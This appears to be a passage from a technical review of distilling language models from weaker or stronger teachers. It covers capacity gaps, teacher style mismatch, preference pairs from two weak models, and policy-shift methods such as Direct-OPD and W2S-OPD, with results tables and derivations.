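Bansal and colleagues' teachers differed in size, but neither had been trained with reinforcement learning to write long, explicit reasoning. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) varied size and this training separately. It used Qwen2.5 models of several sizes as teachers, each in a pretrained version and a version trained with reinforcement learning to reason through mathematics problems before answering. Each teacher wrote one solution per problem.

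These results are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the student, tested on MATH500, a set of 500 MATH problems. It scored 60.2% before this training and 80.2% when it went through reinforcement learning itself.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Student, trained on all solutions | Student, trained on correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, with reasoning training | 32.2 | 52.0 | 69.2 |
| 1.5B, with reasoning training | 59.0 | 71.2 | 79.0 |
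| 32B, without reasoning training | 60.4 | 67.2 | – |

The 1.5B teacher produced a better student than a model 21 times its size. The two teachers were about equally accurate on MATH, so that comparison alone doesn't show that reasoning matters more than accuracy. But on AMC 2023, a set of 40 competition problems, the larger teacher scored 42.5% to the smaller one's 27.5%, and its student still did worse. Among the teachers without reasoning training, using a larger one hardly improved the student.

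With the filter, the 1.5B teacher gave the student 94% of the improvement that reinforcement learning would have given it. Yuan and colleagues calculate this share from the teacher's score, but calculating it from the student's starting score gives the same figure. The training took about 1/25 as long as reinforcement learning. That comparison seems to leave out the time spent training the teacher with reinforcement learning, so it is most relevant to a developer who already has a small reasoning model.

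Yuan and colleagues also trained the student only on solutions with wrong final answers, and its average over five benchmarks rose from 30.7% to 43.8%. Training on all solutions gave 45.6%, and training on only correct ones gave 50.8%. The student therefore can't have learned mainly correct answers. It apparently learned from the solutions how to set out a long chain of reasoning, and relied on its own mathematical knowledge for much of the rest. In one case they describe, the teacher's solution was well organised but contained a numerical error. The student's answer grew from 307 tokens before training to 984 after it, followed a similar structure, and was correct. Training seems to have elicited an ability the student already had.

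Good structure isn't always enough. The 0.5B teacher could reason explicitly, but two-thirds of its answers were wrong, and training on all its solutions lowered the student's MATH500 score by 8 points. However, the teacher didn't have to be very strong. For a 32B student, moving from a 1.5B to a 7B reasoning teacher improved the MATH score by 11.4%, and moving to a 32B teacher added only 0.4%. The teachers had also learned from correct answers during their own reinforcement learning, so even the unfiltered results benefited indirectly from an answer key.

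### When a strong teacher's solutions are too hard

All the students in that experiment had at least seven billion parameters, and long reasoning doesn't seem to help far smaller students in the same way. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) trained ten students on solutions to the same 7,500 MATH problems. It tested the effect of length by comparing long solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, which reflects on its steps as it goes, with short ones by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. It tested the effect of teacher size by comparing the 72B and 3B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The table gives each student's average score, in percent, on five mathematics benchmarks.

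| Student | Long solutions | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
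| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

Every student of up to 3B parameters did better with short solutions, and every larger one did better with long solutions. The pattern for teacher size is weaker, since only the three smallest students did better with the 3B teacher. Differences of less than a point mean little, because one of the five benchmarks has just 30 questions and a single extra correct answer on it raises the average by about 0.7 points. These scores only compare training datasets with each other, so they don't show whether training made any student worse.

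A 1.5B model that specialises in mathematics had a much smaller disadvantage with long solutions than the general model of the same size, so size is probably not the direct cause. Li and colleagues suspect that small students lack the background knowledge to follow the reasoning. If so, the crossover at 3B to 7B is specific to these models and should shift as small models improve.

Small students could still benefit from the strong teachers' solutions as part of a mix. When Li and colleagues mixed one part long solutions with four parts short ones, the Qwen2.5-3B student scored 45.9%, better than with either type alone. The same ratio of large-teacher to small-teacher solutions gave 45.8%, about 6 points better than either teacher's solutions alone.

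The mismatch also appears outside mathematics. In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned five base models to follow instructions, using responses from twenty models. Larger and stronger models were not necessarily better teachers, a finding they call the Larger Models' Paradox. The usual ways of rating training data could not accurately predict which teacher would work best, because they are based only on the responses and not on the student.

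*Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reports the same pattern with much newer models. On CL-bench, a test of learning from material in the prompt, the best teacher, Kimi-K3, scored 27.0 but produced the worst student, at 19.7. A mid-ranked teacher produced the best student, at 22.8. The students learned to reason at about the same length as their teachers, even when they didn't pick up the skill being tested.

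The effect persists even when the training data includes only correct solutions. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) studies models that complete tasks by typing commands into a terminal. Each teacher contributed 8,100 successful attempts at a common set of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks on its own, yet its attempts were the least useful for training, and DeepSeek-V3.2's were the most useful. Students learned more from DeepSeek's shortest successes than from its longest, so longer attempts don't explain its advantage. DeepSeek also remained the best teacher after attempts containing error messages were removed, so its advantage didn't come from showing how to recover from errors.

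### When the teacher's style gets in the way

The teacher's writing style may be part of the problem. Li and colleagues found that training on long solutions or a large teacher's solutions mostly changed the probabilities of words such as "wait", "but" and "let", which reflect style more than mathematics. If a student already has a settled way of reasoning, learning a new style could interfere with what it knows.

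Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, tested this on programming problems. The student was Qwen3-8B, already a reasoning model, and the teacher was GPT-OSS-120B. They trained the student on solutions the teacher had written alone, and on solutions the two models had written together in their method, TESSY, which works as follows:

1. The student writes up to 20 tokens, usually starting with a phrase like "Okay, let's see".
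2. A small classifier finds the point where connecting phrases give way to actual problem-solving, and the program deletes everything after it.
3. The teacher continues from that point for up to 20 tokens. A second classifier finds where its text turns back into connecting phrases, and the program cuts it there.
4. The models keep alternating until the reasoning is complete, and the student writes the final answer.

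The teacher still writes about 78% of the tokens. These are the student's scores, in percent, on two sets of programming problems:

| Training data for Qwen3-8B | LiveCodeBench-Pro | OJBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4 | 18.8 |
| Teacher writes everything | 22.1 | 8.7 |
| Student writes, after seeing the teacher's answer | 19.3 | 14.2 |
| Student writes five solutions, teacher picks the best | 26.1 | 18.3 |
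| Teacher and student alternate | 36.7 | 25.4 |

The teacher's own solutions cost the student 3.25 points on LiveCodeBench-Pro and 10.02 on OJBench. The jointly written solutions raised its score by 6.68 points on OJBench and by more than 11 on LiveCodeBench-Pro. (The abstract puts this second gain at 11.25 points and the results table at 11.34.)

Style seems to be only part of the explanation. Training the student on solutions it wrote itself after seeing the teacher's answer also lowered its scores, so a familiar style does not guarantee good training data. Length probably mattered too. With a limit of 40,000 tokens, GPT-OSS-120B alone scored 11 points lower on OJBench than the two models writing together, but with 64,000 tokens it scored slightly higher. The student was also tested with a 40,000-token limit, so it may run out of tokens if it imitates the teacher's longer reasoning. Huang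 and colleagues also did not filter the solutions for correctness, and they acknowledge that better filtering could improve the data further.

The damage also depended on the teacher and the student. With Qwen3-235B, a teacher from the student's own family, alternating was only about 1 point better than using the teacher's solutions directly. The larger student Qwen3-30B-A3B gained about 1 to 2 points from GPT-OSS-120B's own solutions and 6 to 10 points from the joint ones. The pretrained version of Qwen3-8B, which had not yet learned to reason at length, improved with either dataset but still ended up well below the finished Qwen3-8B, so a developer can't avoid the problem by going back to the pretrained model.

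*TraceForge* (2026), which tests a method for rewriting a teacher's reasoning in the style of the student's model family, reports a more extreme result. It trained two students on the same final answers from GPT-6.1-SOL but with reasoning from different sources. One student scored 59.2% on HumanEval+ and 60.1% on MBPP+, two sets of short programming tasks, and the other scored 3.7% and 6.6%. Scores that low suggest that the second student had almost stopped producing working programs, rather than just learned too little. Reasoning from a different source can also differ in content, so style may not account for the whole gap. Rewriting the reasoning of another strong teacher, Fable 5, produced more ordinary gains of 3.7 and 7.1 points.

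Training data can be useful even when it looks unfamiliar to the student. Some methods choose reasoning steps to which the student already gives a high probability. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) argues that this discards the most valuable part of a strong teacher's work, such as a way to break up a problem that the student would not have produced. TESSY tries to avoid this by making only the connecting phrases familiar. In on-policy distillation, all the text is familiar, but the teacher can score only the ideas that the student produces.

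### The capacity gap

A stronger teacher can be worse for the student even when the student has access to all of the teacher's token probabilities. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) studied this in pretraining, where the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities across ordinary text. The researchers trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and looked for a formula to predict how good the student would be.

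They measure each model by its loss, the average cross-entropy on new text, where lower is better. A student with *N<sub>S</sub>* parameters that trains on *D<sub>S</sub>* tokens from a teacher with loss *L<sub>T</sub>* reaches a loss of

$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{d_1\,\tilde{L}_S}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

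The first term is the teacher's own loss. Everything after the plus sign is how much higher the student's loss is than the teacher's. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or sees more tokens, so with unlimited size and data the student's loss would equal the teacher's. The unexplained letters are positive constants that Busbridge and colleagues fitted to their training runs. The teacher's size and training data don't appear because they affect the student only through *L<sub>T</sub>*.

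The middle bracket compares the two models as learners. The symbol with the tilde is the loss the student would have reached with ordinary training on the same number of tokens. If the teacher's loss is high compared with this, the student is the better learner, and the bracket shrinks the gap between the student's loss and the teacher's. As the teacher improves, the bracket rises toward 1, and the teacher becomes harder for the student to match. The constant *d*<sub>1</sub> sets the point where one regime changes to the other.

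A better teacher therefore lowers the first term but raises the second. Suppose that for a certain student the second term is 9/*L<sub>T</sub>*³ (the numbers are invented). A teacher with a loss of 3.0 gives a student loss of 3.33. Improving the teacher to 2.5 lowers the student's loss to 3.08, but improving it further to 2.0 raises the student's loss to 3.13. This rise in the student's loss as the teacher improves is called the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues saw it in their experiments, and found that the KL divergence between teacher and student always grew as the teacher improved. A larger student, or one trained on more data, can benefit from a better teacher before further improvements to the teacher raise the student's loss.

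The formula predicted the students' losses to within about 1%. But its second term is always positive, so it can't describe a student that beats its teacher, as some of the students did. Like the mathematics of weak-to-strong training, it captures only part of what happens. It also describes loss on general text, so the small-student results for worked solutions resemble the capacity gap but aren't direct evidence for the formula.

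#### When distillation beats ordinary training

The same experiments show that, with enough data or compute, a student that learns directly from text always does at least as well as one that learns from a teacher. Direct training can approach the best solution for a model of that size, whereas distillation can do so only with an ideal teacher. Distillation does better with less data or compute, and the amount at which direct training catches up increases with the size of the student.

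Distillation also takes extra computation, because the teacher must run once on each token to supply its probabilities. Training the student on a token takes about three times as much computation as running it once, so a teacher that takes three times as much computation to run as the student doubles the total. If the developer also has to train the teacher, and will use it for only one student, ordinary training always gives a better student for the same total computation. Distillation makes sense when the teacher already exists, or when the developer can use it for several students or as a product.

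### Which teacher to choose

A cheap, weaker teacher is most attractive for worked solutions when a program can check the answers and the teacher solves a reasonable share of the problems. The success rate it needs to break even depends on the cost per solution, and developers can estimate both models' success rates from a few hundred attempts before buying the rest of the solutions. A weaker teacher is also a good choice when the student has the knowledge but doesn't yet reason at length, since a modest reasoning model can show it how.

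A strong teacher is easier to justify when nobody can check the answers, or when the problems are so hard that a weak model almost never solves them. With problems that hard, extra attempts by the weak model mostly produce more solutions to the easier ones, and the student may learn little about the hard ones. The student also has to be able to learn from the teacher's solutions. For a small student, shorter solutions, or a mixture with only a minority of long ones, seem safer than the strong teacher's full reasoning. For a student that is already a good reasoning model, the teacher's solutions may need rewriting in a style closer to the student's own.

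Mixing solutions from two models doesn't always help. Bansal and colleagues split a fixed budget between the two Gemma teachers, and two of the three students did worse than with the weak teacher's data alone. When Huang and colleagues mixed equal parts of whole solutions by GPT-OSS-120B and by the student, the student's OJBench score fell from 18.8% to 11.9%. Li and colleagues found a mixture that worked for a small student, but they mixed easy and hard material, which is a different problem from mixing weaker and stronger models' solutions.

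Rules of thumb based on size or model family are also unreliable. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) compared many pairs of teachers and students. The 32-billion-parameter QwQ-32B often taught better than models with 235 and 671 billion parameters. But the small Qwen3-4B-Thinking was a poor teacher for Qwen3-14B, so always choosing a weaker teacher is no safer than always choosing a stronger one. Teachers from model families distant from the student's often did worse, but the paper found no simple rule that predicted the best pairing.

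A small trial is therefore more informative than a leaderboard. *From Weeks to Hours* compares teachers by having each one solve the same 1,000 randomly chosen mathematics problems, training a copy of the student on each set of solutions, and testing the copies. The trial should also test the untrained student, since even the best teacher's solutions may make the student worse.

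## Can the difference between two weak models improve a stronger one?

The difference between two weak models may help improve a stronger one. Suppose a student model answers 80% of questions correctly and two weaker models answer 70% and 60%. Imitating either weaker model could make the student worse, because it can pick up that model's limits. But the changes that would turn the 60% model into the 70% model are mostly improvements, and the student may benefit from making similar changes to its own answers.

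### Preference pairs from two weak models

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Developers often train on such pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Supervised fine-tuning uses only the chosen response.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, propose that a model can improve by learning from the gap in quality between two responses, even if neither is better than what it already writes. They began with UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs, and removed every response written by a model about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the remaining chosen responses lowered its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. Training the original model with DPO instead, on the same responses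 paired with the rejected ones, raised its average to 64.5.

A deliberately simple experiment shows that training on preference pairs can move a model far beyond its data. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct put an average of 5.9 bold section headers in its responses. Fine-tuning on responses with three headers lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headers to two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a header. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headers barely changed the average. The model had learned to add headers rather than to write three, and the pairs didn't show how many were enough.

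The main test used Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe. Its preference data contain responses from models with up to 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4o scored them at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the 8B student but had one small model write every chosen response and a still smaller model from the same family write every rejected one. No model or person compared the responses. These are the average scores on 11 benchmarks and the scores on GSM8K:

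| Preference data (chosen over rejected) | Chosen model, average | Chosen model, GSM8K | Student, average | Student, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 57.2 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 66.2 | 59.3 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 75.7 | 61.1 | 81.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 77.7 | 63.4 | 83.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | – | 63.0 | 84.2 |

On average, the best pair of small models matched the original data, but results differed widely between tasks. Qwen2.5 3B scored 63.1 on the competition problems in MATH, twice the student's 31.2, so the student's gain there came from a stronger model. The GSM8K result with the 1.5B model is better evidence for the hypothesis, because the student gained 3.8 points even though it started almost 10 points ahead of the model that wrote its chosen responses.

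Geng and colleagues tried all 21 combinations of seven Qwen2.5 models to find out what makes a good pair, and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Student models improved more as the rating gap between chosen and rejected responses widened to about 0.55 points, but beyond that, a wider gap didn't help further. The quality of the chosen responses mattered much less once it reached the student's level.

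Two of the combinations made the student worse. Both paired chosen responses from the 72B model with rejected ones from the 32B or 14B model. During training on these pairs, the student became less likely to produce either response. Geng and colleagues suspect that it was unlearning good behaviour, since even the rejected responses were much better than its own. A rejected response may therefore need to be bad compared with the student's own responses, as well as worse than the chosen one.

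#### Why the difference can point in the right direction

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression. In their setting, a model is a direction in *d*-dimensional space, and it labels an input 1 if the input lies on the side of the origin that the direction points toward, and 0 otherwise. One direction labels every input correctly, and a model's accuracy depends only on its angle from that direction. The student, with 80% accuracy, is 36° away, and the teachers, with 70% and 60% accuracy, are 54° and 72° away.

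When both teachers give an input the same label, the chosen and rejected labels are identical and the pair has no effect. The remaining pairs push the student, on average, along the better teacher's direction minus the worse teacher's. Each teacher's component toward the truth is the cosine of its angle from the true direction. This is 0.588 for the better teacher and 0.309 for the worse one, so the difference has a component of 0.279 toward the truth. That component is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other, however poor both are.

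The difference also contains the teachers' errors, which could reinforce the student's own. Write α₀, α<sub>c</sub> and α<sub>r</sub> for the cosines of the student, the better teacher and the worse one, and *e*₀, *e<sub>c</sub>* and *e<sub>r</sub>* for the parts of their directions at right angles to the truth. A short enough run of training improves the student if

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c-e_r\rangle$$

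The left side is about 0.096 in the example. The right side is large only if the teachers' errors align with the student's, and unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. Geng and colleagues calculate that, with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of random teacher pairs with these accuracies would improve the student.

The improvement can be very small, though. If all three models' errors are at right angles to one another, moving the student the best distance along the teachers' difference raises it from 80% to only about 80.2%, because the difference is mostly error. If the two teachers' errors point the same way, subtracting one teacher from the other cancels most of the error, and the same calculation gives about 87%. The ideal pair would therefore make the same mistakes and differ almost only in quality. Two models from one family come closer to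 this than two unrelated ones, and two versions of a single model come closer still.

### Policy shifts as rewards

Reinforcement learning produces such a pair, because a developer can keep a copy of the model from before the training. Geng and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Zhu and colleagues that used a 1.5B model from before and after alignment training to align a 7B model. Feng and colleagues do something similar for mathematical reasoning. Their method, Direct On-Policy Distillation (Direct-OPD), works as follows:

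1. Train a small model with reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, and keep the versions from before and after.
2. Have the larger student write the first 2,048 tokens of a solution.
3. At each position, take the 16 tokens the student considers most likely. For each one, compute how much reinforcement learning raised or lowered its log-probability in the small model.
4. Make the tokens with positive changes more likely in the student and those with negative changes less likely. A KL penalty keeps the student near its starting point.

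No program checks the student's answers during this training. The change in log-probability is the policy shift. For a whole response *y* to a prompt *x*, it is

$$\Delta(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{after}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)$$

Under one assumption, this is the reward that trained the small model, apart from its scale and a constant for each prompt. Suppose that reinforcement learning maximised the average reward *r* minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. The best possible result multiplies each response's original probability by an exponential of its reward:

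$$\pi_{\text{after}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

*Z*(*x*) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Dividing by the original probability and taking logarithms gives

$$\Delta(y \mid x) = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

*Z*(*x*) is the same for every response to a prompt, and β changes only the scale, so the shift ranks those responses in the same order as the reward does.

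The student then maximises the average shift minus α times its own KL divergence from its starting point. By the same reasoning, its best result is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{student}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Suppose a solution has two possible next steps, one good and one bad. The student gives the good step a probability of 0.9. Reinforcement learning has raised the small model's probability for that step from 0.2 to 0.4. Copying the small model would pull the student down toward 0.4. With α = 1, Direct-OPD instead multiplies the student's 0.9 by 0.4/0.2, which gives 1.8. It multiplies the student's 0.1 for the bad step by 0.6/0.8, which gives 0.075. After rescaling, the good step has a probability of 1.8/1.875, or 0.96. A larger α changes the student less, and with α = 2 the result is about 0.94.

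The student improves only if reinforcement learning improved the small model. If reinforcement learning had lowered the small model's probability from 0.4 to 0.2, the same calculation would lower the student's from 0.9 to about 0.77.

The equality between shift and reward is also an idealisation. When Feng and colleagues trained small models themselves, they set the KL penalty to zero, so the formula with β does not describe those runs. Direct-OPD also scores each token by its immediate shift and ignores the token's effect on later tokens. The shift records what reinforcement learning changed, and it may resemble the reward without being equal to it.

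#### Results on competition problems

As mentioned earlier, R1-Distill-7B fell to roughly 50% on AIME 2024 when it copied this small model. Using the small model's shift instead raised its score to 63.1%. The table gives percentage scores on two years of the competition, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem. It shows the small model before and after reinforcement learning, and the students before and after Direct-OPD.

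| Model | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after | AIME 2025, before | AIME 2025, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model (1.5B) | 28.5 | 51.3 | 24.0 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 | 58.3 | 36.8 | 43.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7 | 63.1 | 40.5 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 68.8 |

The two larger students improved even though they were already ahead of the small model. Reinforcement learning had raised a second small model from 61.8% to 72.5% on AIME 2024. Using this model instead of the first raised Qwen3-1.7B to 59.0%, almost the same result. The small model's final score is therefore a poor predictor of how useful its shift will be.

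The transfer to Qwen3-1.7B took about four hours on eight A100 processors. According to Feng and colleagues, another group needed at least a week on 32 of them to reach a similar score by direct reinforcement learning. That comparison leaves out the time spent training the small model, but another experiment includes it. Feng and colleagues trained R1-Distill-1.5B for up to 1,500 steps and transferred its shift to R1-Distill-7B. The 7B model scored higher this way than after the same number of steps of direct reinforcement learning. With 32 processors, 1,500 steps took about 160 hours on the small model and 320 on the large one, so training the small model and transferring its shift used about half as much processor time. The shift from only 300 steps was weaker. The experiment shows that the method is more efficient over a run of this length, but it doesn't show that direct reinforcement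 learning would produce a worse model if it continued.

#### When the shift becomes unreliable

A shift is a ratio of two probabilities, so it can be large even when both are tiny. Suppose a small model gives a token a probability of 0.00001 before reinforcement learning and 0.0001 after it. The ratio is 10, five times the ratio for the good step in the earlier example, but it could easily be noise because both probabilities are close to zero.

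This may explain why longer training responses made Direct-OPD less effective. After 40 training steps with responses of about 2,000 tokens, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 48.8% on the two competitions. With responses of about 6,000 tokens, it moved further in the direction of the small model's shift but averaged only 45.6%. Feng and colleagues suggest that the later parts of a long student solution are unlike what the small model would write, so its shift there is large but uninformative.

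The strength of the KL penalty matters for the same reason. A penalty that is too weak lets the student drift into text to which both versions of the small model assign low probability, while one that is too strong prevents the student from following the shift. The best strength differed between pairs of models, and a higher average shift did not reliably mean a higher test score. Feng and colleagues therefore adjust the penalty during training, raising α by 1% when the average shift of the student's likely tokens is positive and lowering it by 1% when it is negative, within fixed limits. This keeps the student from simply maximising the shift, but it does not distinguish a meaningful shift from a noisy one.

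### Building a target from other pairs

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, use the difference to construct a new teacher. Language models compute a score for each token, called a logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. Their method, W2S-OPD, adds the difference between two small models' logits to those of the student's starting version:

$$z_{\text{target}} = z_{\text{student}} + c\,(z_{+} - z_{-})$$

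Here *z*<sub>+</sub> comes from the better small model, *z*<sub>−</sub> comes from the worse one, and *c* sets the strength of the shift. The student learns to match the resulting probabilities on its own text. For a single token, this target is the same as the optimum in Direct-OPD, with *c* in place of 1/α. In the earlier example, a *c* of 1 would again give the good step a probability of 0.96. The methods differ mainly in how they train the student toward that optimum and how strongly they apply the shift.

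Yu and colleagues also extend the idea to pairs that do not come from reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-8B, without its long reasoning mode, using three different contrasts. These are its averages, in percent, on four sets of mathematics problems and three of programming problems:

| Source of the difference | Better small model, mathematics | Student, mathematics | Student, programming |
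|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.0 | 57.6 |
| 4B model after and before reinforcement learning | 48.8 | 51.8 | 60.9 |
| 4B model and 0.6B model | 14.9 | 23.0 | 58.8 |
| 4B model with a correct hint and with a wrong one | 14.9 (without hints) | 18.4 | 58.7 |

In mathematics, the largest gain does not show that a weak model taught a stronger one, because after reinforcement learning the 4B model was far more accurate on these problems than the 8B student, despite being smaller. Training the student to copy the 4B model directly also worked well, raising its accuracy to 46.5%. W2S-OPD raised it further, above the 4B model's own accuracy. W2S-OPD also slightly improved the student's score on IFBench, a test of instruction following, whereas copying slightly lowered it.

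The contrast between the 4B and 0.6B models is closer to the original idea, because both models were worse than the student. It raised the student's mathematics score by six points, but nearly half of that gain came from one competition, where the score rose from 9.0% to 20.1%. The programming score rose by about one point.

The hints gave a smaller gain, and they require a correct solution to each training problem. They also affected different parts of the text, as Yu and colleagues found by looking at the 1% of tokens that each contrast favoured most. With hints, 16.4% of these stated the final answer, compared with 3.8% of all tokens, so part of the signal probably just reflected the answer in the hint.

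### Using the shift only to speed up learning

In Direct-OPD and W2S-OPD, the difference between the small models determines the direction of the student's updates. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, object that this difference contains only the improvements that a small model made. In their method, a verifier marks the student's own answers and determines the direction of each update. The difference between the small models changes only the size of part of that update.

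At each token, reinforcement learning produces a vector of changes to the student's logits. Park and colleagues split this vector into a part along the small model's shift and a part perpendicular to it, then multiply the first part by 1.5. A vector with length 3 along the shift and 4 perpendicular to it becomes 4.5 along and 4 perpendicular. If the first part points 3 against the shift, it becomes 4.5 against. The method therefore also speeds up learning when the verifier's feedback contradicts the small model, although Park and colleagues phase in this effect gradually at the start of training.

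When the verifier gives no signal, the student's update is zero, and the small model cannot enlarge it. This protects the student from a bad shift, but it also limits the method. In one experiment, most of a 1.7B student's answers to logic puzzles were invalid, so nearly all its attempts at a given puzzle received the same reward, and comparing them produced no update.

The method worked very well when the student could already solve some problems. Park and colleagues used a 4B teacher that solved only 29% of a set of puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, and with its help an 8B student solved about 88%. As training went on, less and less of the student's update lay along the teacher's shift, so the teacher contributed most at the beginning.

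Park and colleagues also compared their method with the other two. The table gives the results, in percent, for 8B students with 4B teachers:

| Training | AIME 2024 | Truth-teller puzzles | Text-manipulation puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6 | 11.0 | 3.0 |
| Direct-OPD | 35.0 | 49.2 | 29.2 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 46.6 | 54.2 | 35.5 |
| Copying the teacher | 46.9 | 55.0 | 35.1 |
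| W2S-OPD | 53.0 | 59.5 | 35.2 |
| Reverse distillation | 66.9 | 73.3 | 42.2 |
| *Teacher's own score* | *42.5* | *57.5* | *32.0* |

The scores for trained students are averages over five points during training, so they depend on how fast a student learns as well as how good its final result is. They also don't include the compute used to train the teacher. Even so, Direct-OPD's poor results conflict with Feng and colleagues' finding that it beat direct reinforcement learning.

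The choice of students may explain some of the conflict. All of Park and colleagues' students began well below their teachers, so copying helped them, whereas R1-Distill-7B began above its teacher and copying hurt it. A penalty that keeps the student near its starting point does more harm when that starting point is poor. Park and colleagues took the settings for Direct-OPD from the original paper, although Feng and colleagues had found that the best penalty differs between pairs of models. W2S-OPD has the same optimum for each token as Direct-OPD but scored much higher, which suggests that the settings and training procedure also matter a lot.

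### Contrasting a stronger and a weaker teacher

Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision*, train a student using one teacher that is better than the student and one that is worse. Their method raises the student's probability for a token only if the strong teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student does and the weak teacher gives it a lower one. It lowers the probability if the order is reversed. Both gaps must exceed five percentage points, and other tokens have no effect. Unlike the other methods, this one uses the weak model as an example of what to avoid, and the direction of improvement comes partly from a stronger teacher.

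W2S-OPD did well on several kinds of task. When asked questions about a passage, Llama 3.2 3B correctly declined to answer 46.2% of the unanswerable ones before training and 73.0% after it, compared with 69.5% for the strong teacher. In mathematics, a 1.5B student trained with W2S-OPD solved 77.5% of 173 problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 75.1% for the best version of ordinary on-policy distillation, a difference of only four problems. On a separate mathematics test that allowed one attempt per problem, W2S-OPD did better, with 25.5% against 23.8%.

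With the Llama models, W2S-OPD's score for exact answers on the passage questions fell from 54.2% to 3.4% because the student had learned to begin its responses with the wrong kind of bracket, which the checking program rejected. Hou and colleagues traced this to the constructed target, which gave the invalid opening an average probability of 71.1%, compared with 1.25% under the strong teacher. Adding differences between logits multiplies probabilities by a ratio, so an opening that is rare under both teachers can become the most likely one if it is much rarer under the weak teacher. The five-point margin prevents this, because a token with a probability of 1.25% under the strong teacher cannot qualify to be raised.

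Formatting was only part of the problem, since W2S-OPD still scored 34.7%, well below the untrained student, when the error was ignored. But the failure doesn't show that the method is generally unreliable, because in the same study it improved the Llama student's instruction following from 17.8% to 19.8%, ahead of the strong teacher's 18.7%. Hou and colleagues' own method reached 21.7%. Each of these comparisons comes from a paper that proposes one of the competing methods, so an independent test with settings tuned for each method would be more convincing than any of the rankings.

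### Where the information comes from

In Direct-OPD, a program marked the small model's answers during reinforcement learning, and the small model's policy shift records how that feedback changed it. The shift adds no knowledge about which answers are right beyond that feedback. It lets the student benefit from the same feedback without having its own answers marked. This can save a lot of computation, but it would not help a developer who cannot reliably mark the small model's answers.

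Most of the other experiments also use correct answers. Reverse distillation uses them to train the teacher and to mark the student. W2S-OPD with hints requires a correct solution to each problem. Hou and colleagues used correct answers to select training prompts, keeping those that the weak teacher failed in all eight attempts and the strong teacher solved at least once. In mathematics, their method still had a slight lead without this selection, but the strong teacher had learned from checkable rewards. These results show that correct feedback can be reused across models, which is different from a strong model improving when its feedback is often wrong.

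The best evidence without such rewards comes from Geng and colleagues' preference pairs. They assume only that the larger of two models in a family usually writes the better response. GPT-4o preferred the larger model's response in 80.5% of the pairs, and training on GPT-4o's choices instead gave a slightly lower average score, 62.9 compared with 63.4. The student also improved on open-ended requests. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges responses to general instructions, rose from 12.2 to 36.1, compared with 32.8 for the original Tülu 3 data. Yu and colleagues' contrast between the 4B and 0.6B models also needs no answers during the student's training, though they tested it only on mathematics and programming.

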